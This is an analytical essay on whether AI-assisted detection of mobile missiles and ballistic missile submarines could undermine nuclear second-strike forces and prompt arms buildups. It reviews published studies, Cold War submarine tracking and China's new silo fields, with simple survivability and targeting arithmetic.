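# Will AI-enabled threats to nuclear second-strike forces drive new arms buildups?

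## The argument that better detection leads to more weapons

Nuclear deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if some of those weapons would still work after an enemy struck first. The weapons that could survive such a strike and be used to retaliate are called a second-strike force, and survivability is the likelihood that enough of them would survive to retaliate. A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a first strike meant to destroy all or nearly all of an enemy's nuclear forces.

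Military planners have three main ways to protect a nuclear force. They can harden it, for instance by putting intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in reinforced underground silos. They can conceal it by moving missiles on mobile launchers (vehicles that carry, raise and fire them) or by sending them to sea in nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). Or they can own more weapons than an attacker could expect to destroy. Most nuclear powers mix these methods, so when one becomes less effective, they rely more on the others.

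A recurring claim in writing on AI and nuclear weapons is that AI will expose hidden forces, and that the states that own them will respond by building more weapons or new kinds of weapon. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the dangers of competition to build human-level AI, makes the first part of this claim. It argues that AI-based intelligence work may make warheads, ICBMs and submarines much easier to locate, and that a state that knew their positions could strike first with much less fear of retaliation.

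### The four links

The argument has four steps, and any of them can fail. The first is that AI makes hidden forces easier to find. Software can sort satellite images and sonar recordings faster than human analysts can, and it can combine sources that analysts wouldn't have time to compare. But it can only work with what the sensors collect, and the side that is hiding can adapt. For this reason, *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of autonomous systems and nuclear risk, says the threat to mobile ICBMs would undermine deterrence "if this capability were robust".

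Governments also have to believe that their forces have become easier to find. A defence ministry may miss a rival's breakthrough, since the rival will try to keep it secret, or it may fear one that does not exist. Such a mistaken fear can set off the remaining steps toward a buildup even without any working technology.

The belief then has to shape what governments buy. Arsenals grow for many reasons, so growth alone is poor evidence that a government fears detection. In March 2026, for example, President Emmanuel Macron disclosed a plan to enlarge the French arsenal. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the plan's stated purpose was to strengthen the security of other European states.

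Finally, the argument holds only if governments choose more weapons, or new ones, over the alternatives. A worried state could buy decoys, dig tunnels, quieten its submarines or jam the enemy's sensors. It could also adopt launch on warning, firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. That requires early-warning radars and satellites but no extra missiles.

An episode from 1961 suggests that better detection can lead to new deployments. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, retells it from a book by the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg. During the crisis over West Berlin, the Kennedy administration let Moscow know that new photographic satellites had revealed how far the Soviet Union lagged behind in ICBMs. By Ellsberg's account, this news drove Nikita Khrushchev to secretly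 send Cuba shorter-range missiles of types the Soviet Union already had. Historians also cite Khrushchev's wish to protect Cuba from invasion, and such mixed motives make it hard to tie any deployment to a single fear.

### What extra launchers buy

Vulnerability can make a larger force attractive because adding launchers sharply reduces the chance of losing all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each mobile launcher. If a state owns *n* launchers and the outcomes are independent, it can expect 0.05 × *n* to survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power *n*. With 50 launchers, the state can expect 2.5 survivors and has an 8% chance of having none. Doubling the force to 100 only doubles the expected survivors to 5, but it cuts the chance of having none by a factor of about 13, to 0.6%.

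Extra launchers also use up the attacker's warheads. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, describes a RAND model of strikes on mobile launchers. Even if the attacker knows exactly where a launcher is, the launcher can drive away while the missile is in flight. To cover one launcher with submarine-launched missiles that take ten minutes to arrive, the attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. If the defender added fifty launchers, the attacker would therefore need another 150 to 250 warheads. If the attacker can fire accurate cruise missiles from close by, one or two per launcher would be enough, so the defender would gain much less from each extra launcher.

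A shared sensor breakthrough would violate the independence assumption. If the attacker learns to recognise one launcher under camouflage netting, it can probably recognise them all. In an extreme case, the attacker's tracking system has a 90% chance of working against every launcher and a 10% chance of working so badly that half of them survive. The average launcher still faces a 95% chance of destruction, but doubling the force no longer makes a perfect strike less likely.

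| | 50 launchers | 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors, either case | 2.5 | 5 |
| Chance of no survivors, independent outcomes | 8% | 0.6% |
| Chance of no survivors, shared breakthrough | 90% | 90% |

If a single breakthrough could expose all of a state's launchers, the state would do better to buy a different kind of weapon that the breakthrough does not affect. Even when each launcher's survival is independent of the others, adding launchers is not the only option. If decoys and better hiding cut the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher from 95% to 90%, a force of 50 would have 5 expected survivors and a 0.5% chance that none survive. Doubling the force to 100 at the original 95% would achieve about the same. The arithmetic therefore supports a buildup as one sensible response among several, and a government's choice will depend on what launchers and decoys cost.

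### Accuracy, sensors and the small part of AI

The best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy has little to do with AI. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made it in "The New Era of Counterforce", a 2017 article in *International Security*, and summarised it in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). Their firmest numbers concern accuracy. In 1985 a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. They calculated that by 2017 better guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's own position had raised that to about 90%. *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), their restatement for physicists, gives roughly 80%, which is still far above the 1985 figure.

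Greater accuracy also eased a problem that targeters call fratricide. A warhead that missed its silo and burst near the ground would raise a dust cloud within six to eight seconds, and the dust could wreck the next incoming warhead. Fewer misses mean less dust, so an attacker can aim several warheads at one silo. Lieber and Press model a strike on a hypothetical field of 200 silos, with two warheads aimed at each. A strike with 1985 ICBMs would have left 42 silos standing, while a comparable strike in 2018 could have destroyed them all. The 2018 result looks slightly too high, because if each warhead has a 75% to 80% chance of success, as they estimate, and the outcomes are independent, between 8 and 13 silos would survive. Destroying all 200 presumably depends on quickly reassigning the targets of failed missiles to reserve ones, which they describe as technically possible without knowing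 whether US war plans include it. They present the model as evidence of a trend rather than a measure of any real arsenal's vulnerability.

Lieber and Press had less to base calculations on when they assessed concealment. They list improvements in remote sensing: more kinds of platform, more kinds of signal, longer observation, sharper resolution and faster transmission. They then use commercial mapping software to estimate how much of North Korea's road network existing US radar satellites and drones could monitor. The satellites could image the roads around North Korean missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and drones could watch the whole network indefinitely. Their model measures how often a sensor could look at a stretch of road, but not whether anyone would recognise a missile launcher in the picture. AI would help most with recognition, but the Belfer Center brief mentions AI only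 once, in a list of technologies that "compounds the impact" of accuracy and sensing.

In the same brief, Lieber and Press write that arms racing "seems nearly inevitable". They reason that the United States will keep improving its sensors and precision weapons for conventional wars, and that because those tools also threaten nuclear arsenals, rivals will have cause for alarm whether or not Washington wants a disarming capability. The argument is plausible, but neither the silo model nor the road model tests it, because neither includes how a threatened government spends its money. Elsewhere in the brief, Lieber and Press are more careful, writing that US capabilities may trigger arms races.

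Critics mostly challenged the technical half of the argument. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think US submarines were vulnerable. Lieber and Press had drawn on the Cold War, when better listening and data processing helped the US Navy find Soviet submarines, and assumed that further advances would help again. Snyder and Pelopidas would instead estimate the greatest distance at which passive sonar (listening for a submarine's own sound, without sending out a signal) could detect a US SSBN, which Lieber and Press had not tried to do. Physics limits that distance however good the processing becomes.

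Ludvik's (2017) generally admiring review in *Article Review 88* pointed out that, because current data are classified, Lieber and Press's article could show how vulnerable submarines once were and how vulnerable they might be, but not how vulnerable they are. Ludvik also noted that Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that the North Korean result does not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China. This matters greatly for buildups because those are two of the states able to build up on a large scale. Still, Ludvik accepted that the trends undermine survivability, and added that small nuclear powers have always lived with doubtful survivability. None of their past crises with a much stronger nuclear power ended in a disarming strike.

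Lieber and Press had already answered much the same objections in the newsletter *Physics and Society*, where the physicist Alvin Saperstein wrote that nothing in their article threatened submarine-launched missiles. They replied in March 2018 that the United States had at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine, and that new US submarines would have to evade whatever sensors appear over the next 30 to 40 years. In the same exchange, two MIT researchers, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, objected that the article listed improvements in finding forces but none in hiding them, and that "nearly inevitable" required much stronger evidence. Lieber and Press conceded that countermeasures can work, and said that this is why rich countries will find it easier than poor ones to keep their forces secure. They did not address the evidence for arms racing. Neither side had the measurements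 needed to settle the submarine dispute, but the critics seem to be right about arms racing, which Lieber and Press predict in these writings but do not test.

### A capability that only has to be believed

Von Hippel worried less about whether Russian and Chinese forces really are vulnerable than that articles saying so would strengthen the case of worst-case analysts in those countries. He also expected the attacker's side to build larger forces, because attacking all of a country's missiles, airfields and command posts takes a great many warheads, while a few are enough to devastate the country. The other result would be launch on warning. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and about 10 from the North Atlantic to Moscow, so a government planning to launch on warning has only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. In 1983 the Soviet warning system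 gave a false alarm when it registered sunlight on clouds as missile plumes.

Geist and Lohn's RAND study generalized the point about belief. It drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, on how AI might affect nuclear security by 2040. In the first, a group that included many RAND researchers considered hypothetical futures, such as one in which China had reached nuclear parity with the United States and Russia. In the second, AI researchers and nuclear specialists discussed questions including whether AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. In the third, people working on policy, some from the US Army and the State Department, discussed how to thwart an enemy who tried to do this. They suggested attacking the sensors and communications rather than the AI.

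Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought the task was too hard even for advanced AI because data would be scarce and decoys plentiful. "Alarmists" thought AI could upset the nuclear balance, and that even algorithms that barely worked would be enough to frighten an adversary. "Subversionists" cared most about how easily an opponent can fool AI. At the second workshop, a group dominated by nuclear specialists concluded that AI could find the launchers. A group that included an expert on generating convincing fake data disagreed, arguing that states would learn to deceive the trackers.

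The study's own thesis is close to the Alarmists'. A tracking system, Geist and Lohn write, "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and one that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that does. They compare it to missile defence, which has stoked arms competition even where the technology was not viable. They predict that a state that fears for its second-strike force would come under pressure either to strike first or to expand its arsenal, and they cite new Russian weapons as a warning. But the Subversionists' point implies that a government confident it can fool the trackers has less reason to build, even if its confidence is misplaced.

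The workshops are useful for identifying possible mechanisms, and the disagreement between the groups is itself informative. But they cannot show how likely any mechanism is, or what leaders in Moscow or Beijing believe, since the participants were mostly American researchers and officials guessing at those leaders' views. Geist and Lohn also suspected that their AI engineers were more interested in AI safety than is usual in the field, so the complacent view may have been underrepresented. If perception drives buildups, the evidence has to come from what the leaders themselves say and what they then buy.

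The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) made a start on collecting such evidence. Over two years, it held workshops and published three volumes of essays by experts from the Euro-Atlantic region, East Asia and South Asia. The project's final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), also reviewed the AI and modernisation plans of eight nuclear-armed states. All eight had made AI a priority, but official sources gave little detail about how they would use it in their nuclear forces.

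Boulanin and colleagues agree with RAND that a state may come to think a rival's investment in AI, even outside the nuclear field, will one day threaten its second-strike force, and may react before the technology exists. They are less pessimistic about the overall effect, partly because they expect nuclear forces to adopt AI slowly and steadily. The effect on stability depends on who gains. A dominant power that uses AI to improve its forces weakens a lesser rival's deterrent, but a weaker power that uses AI well could restore the balance. They also found it hard to imagine AI setting off a nuclear war without political tension and poor communication. They write only of "measures" that could reduce stability, which could mean launch on warning as well as more warheads.

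### Buildup or crisis

Inadvertent escalation, in which the two sides' actions lead to nuclear use that neither intended, has attracted more attention in the AI literature than arms buildups. It could unfold in days rather than years and requires no new warheads. Barry Posen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the theory for a Cold War clash in Europe. James Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) updates it for AI, especially for advanced conventional weapons that AI has made more capable. According to its abstract, the article builds on three ideas from the older theory: the security dilemma, the "fog of war", and military doctrine and strategy.

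The sequence starts in a conventional war between two nuclear powers. One side uses AI to find and hit mobile targets such as air-defence radars and short-range missiles. The same sensors and missiles could also reach nuclear launchers and command posts, some of which may sit close to the conventional targets or look much like them. This creates a security dilemma, because what the attacker regards as ordinary military efficiency looks to the defender like preparation for a disarming strike. When the defender loses a radar or a few launchers, it cannot tell whether the loss was accidental or the start of a larger attack, and AI-assisted operations leave less time to find out. A doctrine that rewards acting early may make matters worse. The defender disperses its nuclear forces or raises their alert level, and the attacker may read that as preparation to fire. Geist and Lohn describe several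 ways this could lead to nuclear use: the defender fires before it loses its weapons, it retaliates after a failed disarming strike, or the crisis causes an accident.

Johnson's account therefore predicts danger in a crisis first, and buildups at most as a consequence, if governments recognize that danger in peacetime and arm against it. A state with 100 launchers could lose five in a confused week of fighting and still trust its deterrent, but a state with ten could not. By that reasoning, some buildups would lower the risk Johnson describes, provided the extra weapons were hard to find and did not alarm the other side into a faster attack.

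More recent work still mostly concerns the dangers AI poses in a crisis. Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a policy note for a commission set up by the Dutch government, covers "military escalation dynamics" and strategic deterrence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists risks including machine miscalculation, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball worries that commanders will have less time to judge and will put too much trust in machine outputs that sound confident. Kimball also describes the United States, China and Russia as upgrading their arsenals to close "perceived nuclear deterrence gaps", but does not attribute those gaps to AI-assisted detection.

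The plainest recent statement that detection has improved comes from Paul Bracken of Yale, whom the RAND study quoted in 2018 on the threat that technologies such as AI pose to small deterrent forces. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) writes that AI, combined with drones, sensors in space and hacked phones, now makes it possible to track and destroy mobile targets, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to an American car insurer's phone app, which learns a customer's driving habits well enough to tell when a teenager is driving instead. But the customer installed the app in exchange for a discount, while a missile crew will do what it can to give off no signal at all. Bracken also writes that no advantage in this competition lasts long, because each improvement leads to a counter.

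## Whether mobile missiles and submarines can be found

Long before modern AI, American forces tracked Soviet nuclear weapons that most outside experts thought nobody could find. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) reconstructs that effort from declassified histories and officials' recollections. It shows that hiding can fail and how the Soviet Union adapted.

### The Cold War precedent

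Early Soviet SSBNs carried short-range missiles, so they had to sail from bases in the western Soviet Union into the Atlantic, through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The US Navy watched that route with SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones. Sound slows as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend toward the depth where they travel slowest and stay near it, so a submarine's noise can carry for hundreds of miles. SOSUS gave only a rough position, but that was enough to direct a search by aircraft and quiet attack submarines, which sometimes followed a Soviet boat for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the boats they were trailing at least three times.

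The Soviet navy escaped detection mainly by changing where its submarines sailed. In the 1970s it introduced the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters close to home. Other Soviet forces could guard the submarines in these "bastions", and the water was too shallow for sound to carry as well as it did in the Atlantic. The US Navy responded with ships that towed long sonar arrays and with microphone networks it could lay at short notice, and it reportedly tapped Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled feeling "very comfortable" that his forces could do serious damage to the Soviet SSBN fleet, though no war tested this.

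The Delta was an arms buildup in a broad sense, because it carried a new missile. But the submarines became safer because of the missile's range and the guarded waters, not because there were more of them. Soviet designers also made later boats much quieter. Long and Green don't show that fear of being trailed produced the Delta, and a navy has other reasons to want longer-range missiles. When its land-based forces were vulnerable in the 1960s, Moscow likewise combined a buildup with other measures. It built more ICBMs and fitted them with multiple warheads, but it also hardened their silos and cut the time needed to launch in a crisis from hours to minutes.

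The evidence on mobile missiles is thinner. The Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25 in 1985, and that July the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack such targets. American agencies listened for radio traffic between launchers, support vehicles and headquarters. A 1988 air force analysis found that crews could retarget ten Minuteman ICBMs in just under 12 minutes. The Pentagon's Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment was meant to use expert systems, a form of AI built from hand-written rules, to turn reconnaissance reports into revised nuclear targeting plans.

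How well any of this worked remains secret. A declassified history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has two pages on the hunt for mobile missiles, but censors blacked out both. Long and Green infer some success from hints elsewhere. The official goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the force, so a strike that barely met it could have left a quarter to half of the missiles intact. That would have limited the damage to the United States without disarming the Soviet Union.

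Sceptics who doubt that mobile missiles can be found usually point to the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States launched about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Long and Green call the comparison misleading. Nobody had mapped the Scuds' hiding places before the war, a Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, and pilots with conventional bombs needed more exact positions than a nuclear attacker would. Iraqi crews also used landlines and couriers, so American intelligence had little to intercept. These are good objections, but a nuclear power could copy the crews' radio silence if it accepted slower and less reliable contact with its launchers.

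Since 1991 the United States has added stealth drones, small ground sensors and software that combines intercepted signals within moments. Long and Green conclude that mobile forces are less safe than most experts assume and suggest that a costly nuclear arms race with China could follow.

### From a radar image to a destroyed launcher

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, track it, and hit it before it moves too far. AI helps most with identifying and tracking.

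Ordinary satellite cameras are poor at detection because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these cameras can see the ground about 30% of the time over land. Using a year of weather data for four US submarine and bomber bases, they found that all four would have been visible at once less than 1% of the time.

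Space-based radar works at night and through cloud, but it is expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a 21-satellite system that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to build, and about as much again to run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40% of the time. Covering the area 75% of the time at the same one-metre resolution would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra satellite costing about $1 billion.

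Thomas MacDonald, one of the two MIT critics of Lieber and Press, tested the idea most directly in *Hide and Seek* (2021). He designed several satellite constellations and simulated how often they would detect moving launchers. He then modelled how an attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location would grow, and how many warheads a strike would need against a large or a smaller nuclear power. He found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat it.

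Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran cite the Finnish company ICEYE, which builds 85-kilogram radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. They count 18 in orbit, based on a 2021 source, but ICEYE has launched dozens more since. Each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 plan. A hundred of them would cost $500 million to $1 billion, not far below the price of one large satellite, so the cost of coverage has fallen much less than the cost per satellite. Fetter and Sankaran still think hundreds or thousands of small radars could watch the Earth's surface persistently. MacDonald's price may therefore be out of date, but his point about countermeasures doesn't depend on it.

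Next, the attacker has to tell launchers from other traffic. Fetter and Sankaran note that an algorithm that wrongly flags 0.01% of other vehicles could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies a million other vehicles per launcher. They also describe an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles that did well until the testers changed the viewing angle and the number of missiles. It was then right about 25% of the time but reported 90% success.

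This evidence is old by AI standards. The Air Force result became public in 2021, and Fetter and Sankaran also cite a 2020 warning that progress in deep learning was becoming unaffordable, but the field has kept progressing since. If the error rate in recognizing launchers fell a hundredfold, there would be only one false target for each real launcher, and an attacker with enough warheads could strike both.

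Deception is harder to overcome, because even a perfect classifier needs a visible difference. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an ICBM and launcher that would fit inside a vehicle outwardly identical to a common lorry. A defender can also use camouflage, jammers and fake radio transmissions, and generative AI makes the fake transmissions easier to produce in bulk. If the defender keeps its best tricks out of peacetime exercises, the attacker can't train its software on them.

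An attacker must also keep track of a launcher after finding it. One radar mode detects moving vehicles by the slight frequency shift in their echoes, but it loses a vehicle that stops. The attacker must then find the launcher again in ordinary radar images, and if the launcher has entered a tunnel or a crowded depot, the attacker may follow the wrong vehicle out. AI could make better guesses about which vehicle is the launcher, though longer gaps between observations leave more candidates.

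The RAND model assumed that the attacker's missiles arrive in ten minutes, but Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. Suppose a launcher travels at 40 km/h and each warhead destroys any launcher within a circle 5 km across. After 30 minutes the launcher could be up to 20 km away in either direction, so the attacker must cover 40 km of road, which takes 8 warheads. If the launcher can drive off the road in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle 40 km across, which is 64 times the area that one warhead covers.

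| Minutes since the last known position | Warheads needed, single road | Warheads needed, open country |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 20 | 6 | 29 |
| 30 | 8 | 64 |

The open-country figures are somewhat too low for a launcher at full speed, because circles can't cover an area without overlapping. With the most efficient overlap, 64 warheads becomes about 77. But a heavy launcher would be slower on rough ground, and at 20 km/h the 64 falls to 16. Fetter and Sankaran's own ranges are similar, at several to a dozen warheads per launcher on a single road and at least several dozen if the launcher can use several roads or leave them.

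A 30-minute attack on 100 launchers would take 800 warheads if the launchers were confined to single roads and 6,400 if they could drive across open country. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The example also suggests that a country could enable its launchers to drive farther instead of building more of them. Doubling the number of launchers doubles the warheads an attacker needs, while doubling the distance each can drive across open country quadruples them.

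The attacker could avoid needing a barrage by sending new coordinates to missiles in flight. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them because it fears that an enemy could interfere. Its ballistic missile warheads also can't manoeuvre once released, about ten minutes after launch. To use better tracking, the attacker would therefore need either a very large strike or new missiles, which gives it reasons to build weapons too. Fetter and Sankaran think a capable defender could defeat the tracking with camouflage and deception, but they are unsure whether governments would consider that enough without also building more nuclear weapons.

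### The "transparent ocean"

The case that the oceans will not become transparent has grown stronger since the dispute over Lieber and Press. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez 2026, *International Security*) concludes that a threat to SSBNs is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. It finds that, of the technologies that feature most in the debate, only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection. In a 2025 seminar on this research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez explained that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors don't address what currently limits detection. Space-based sensors and lasers would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future.

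A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance. Coy (2025) points out in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT undergraduate thesis, that a sensor ten times as sensitive therefore reaches only a little more than twice as far. Coy adds that the main difficulty is telling a submarine from natural variations in the field, not sensitivity. Navies already buy some magnetic detectors that rely on quantum effects, and the maker of one claims a range of 1,200 metres.

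Fetter and Sankaran calculate that US ballistic missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of open ocean and stay within range of targets in Russia. They find that if a better magnetic sensor could reliably detect a submarine 5 km away, watching that whole area would take millions of floating sensors. Scanning it just once a day would take 10,000 drones in constant flight.

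Radar satellites are no better at finding submarines. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. At a depth of 100 metres and a speed of 5 knots, the submarine leaves nothing on the surface to detect. Lasers are limited because seawater absorbs most light within a short distance.

Sound travels much farther, and AI can help pick out a faint, regular noise from a loud background, which is a real bottleneck in detection. Sanchez calls the likely gains evolutionary rather than revolutionary, based on how algorithms in the unclassified literature have performed. That is weaker evidence than the physics, because AI keeps improving and navies don't publish their best results.

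A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. When sound spreads evenly in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance. Software that can detect a signal half as strong therefore extends a microphone's range by about 40% and doubles the area it covers. Searching the same area with a thousandth as many microphones would require software that can detect a signal a thousandth as strong. The gains are larger where layers in the water confine the sound. But *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found in simulations that warming water shortens sonar range in most of the areas studied. Growing ship traffic also adds noise.

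A Chinese study from August 2025 seems to contradict this. The South China Morning Post reported that engineers led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute described an AI system that could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%. The system combines data from sonar buoys and underwater microphones with water temperature and salinity, and it adapts when a submarine zigzags or releases decoys. According to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025), it located its target in about 95% of computer simulations.

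A simulation can compare search methods under the same assumptions, but it can't show that those assumptions hold at sea, because the programmers decide how much noise the submarine makes, how sound travels and where the hunt begins. Asia Times reports that Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, say a real system would need several layers of connected sensors, and presumably a great deal of data on the sounds of its targets. Helicopters and buoys also search small areas, so the result probably applies to the last stage of a hunt, after something else has revealed roughly where the submarine is. Even if the 95% figure is accurate, it might not be enough. If ten submarines were at sea and each were found or missed independently, there would be a 40% chance that at least one escaped.

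Others expect much more from AI. David Stupples, quoted in the same Asia Times report, thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. An article from City St George's, University of London, compares the change to meteorology's shift from observing the weather to forecasting it. But weather forecasters have dense, regular measurements of something that doesn't try to evade detection, as submarines do. China has an undersea surveillance programme called Transparent Oceans, but Horowitz (2026) warned in testimony to a US congressional commission that any conclusions about it are tentative because so little is public.

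The reassuring findings apply best to the United States, whose submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Stefanick (2025) argues that hunting them would require enormous spending with a highly uncertain result. Britain and France have only four SSBNs each, so an attacker would have far fewer to find. China's submarines must leave from shallow waters around Hainan, where DW reports that foreign sensors can easily locate them. Fetter and Sankaran think even short-range magnetic sensors could be useful in a narrow passage such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. A modest improvement in detection could therefore worry China even if it made little difference to the United States.

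### What a large lead in AI could change

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will end mutual deterrence. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, they stressed that an attacker must find every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at the same time. A single surviving submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. Lalwani also asked whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

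The opposing view is that a country far enough ahead in AI could disarm its rivals before they had time to adapt, or could use AI to invent new methods of detection. Winter-Levy and Lalwani don't dismiss either possibility. Winter-Levy accepts that temporary windows of vulnerability could open, and points out that the US Navy had such a window against Soviet submarines. Lalwani says that a very rapid takeoff in AI "could really change the calculus".

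How much a lead in AI would matter depends on what makes detection hard. AI can't make seawater clear or stop a magnetic signal from fading with distance, but it might find another signal to measure. A survey of known technologies, such as Sanchez's, can't rule that out.

The number of sensors is a softer limit, because it depends on money and factories. By April 2024 SpaceX operated more than 5,800 Starlink communications satellites, which cost about $250,000 each to build. Cheaper manufacturing could also allow a country to deploy thousands of underwater drones, but other countries would notice them. Coy expects a rival that saw such obvious signs to start on countermeasures.

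AI progress has eased the limits on analysis more than any others, and those gains are also the easiest to hide. A navy could install better sonar software without launching a satellite or putting a new drone in the water. Rivals that couldn't rule this out might build extra weapons as insurance. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI could spur arms races even if it never undermines deterrence, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed them.

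## China's silo fields and what Chinese strategists say

China's nuclear arsenal is growing faster than any other, so it is the best place to look for weapons built as insurance against better detection. In 2021 foreign researchers studying commercial satellite images found three fields of new missile silos in the deserts of northern China. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, and dates the start of construction to March 2020. China is also adding 30 silos for the DF-5, an older missile. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based ICBMs and equal about three-quarters of the US ICBM force.

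China now has about 620 warheads, more than double the roughly 290 it had in 2019, according to Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*. In December 2025, the Pentagon reported a total in the "low 600s" through 2024 and still expected more than 1,000 by 2030, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). The Pentagon also thought that China had loaded missiles into more than 100 of the new silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched satellite images from several companies and saw no widespread loading. But they reach 620 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos, so their estimate isn't fully independent of the Pentagon's. SIPRI's June 2026 estimate was also 620, according to Choi (2026), in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*.

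Nobody has published the order to build the silos, but two specialists using Chinese sources give similar dates for the decision. Zhang thinks China's leaders set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, traces the decision through Xi Jinping's dealings with the missile force. Xi told its officers in December 2012 to build a "powerful" force, made it a full military service in December 2015, and urged it to move faster in 2016. In March 2021, a year after digging began, he called for "strategic deterrent" systems to be built even faster.

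If these dates are right, the decision came before Lieber and Press's 2017 article, RAND's workshops that same year, and most of the writing on AI as a threat to nuclear forces. Chinese experts had been worrying about American surveillance for much longer.

### What Chinese experts calculated

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, examined whether the United States could destroy the DF-31, then China's new road-mobile ICBM. Li first assumed that the United States knew every launcher's location when it fired. A submarine-launched missile takes about 14 minutes to fly 4,000 km. A launcher travelling at 20 km/h covers less than 5 km in that time, and two to four 100-kiloton warheads would cover everywhere it could have reached by road. If the launcher travelled at 40 km/h, the attacker would need 8 to 16 warheads, depending on how dense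 the roads were. Li expected China to have about 20 of these missiles, while the United States had 1,632 suitable warheads on its submarines alone. Mobility would therefore not protect the missiles unless China could also conceal their locations.

China has many more launchers today. Kristensen and colleagues' list of brigades implies a total of 95 to 135 mobile ICBM launchers. At Li's rates, attacking 100 of them would take 200 to 1,600 warheads, even if the attacker had located every one.

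Li was more hopeful about hiding mobile missiles. The American radar system then under discussion would have had 21 satellites, each able to watch a given spot for about 13 minutes per pass. But radar can't see through buildings or hills. If a launcher drives three metres from a row of three-storey buildings, a satellite on the far side of the buildings can see it only from more than 51 degrees above the horizon. Above 70 degrees, the radar can't pick out the launcher because the echo from the ground is too strong. That leaves about a quarter of the possible viewing angles. A steep hillside gives nearly as much cover, and a road lined with trees gives almost complete cover. Li suggested that China move its missiles occasionally in peacetime, in cloudy weather and along sheltered roads, with the warheads kept elsewhere.

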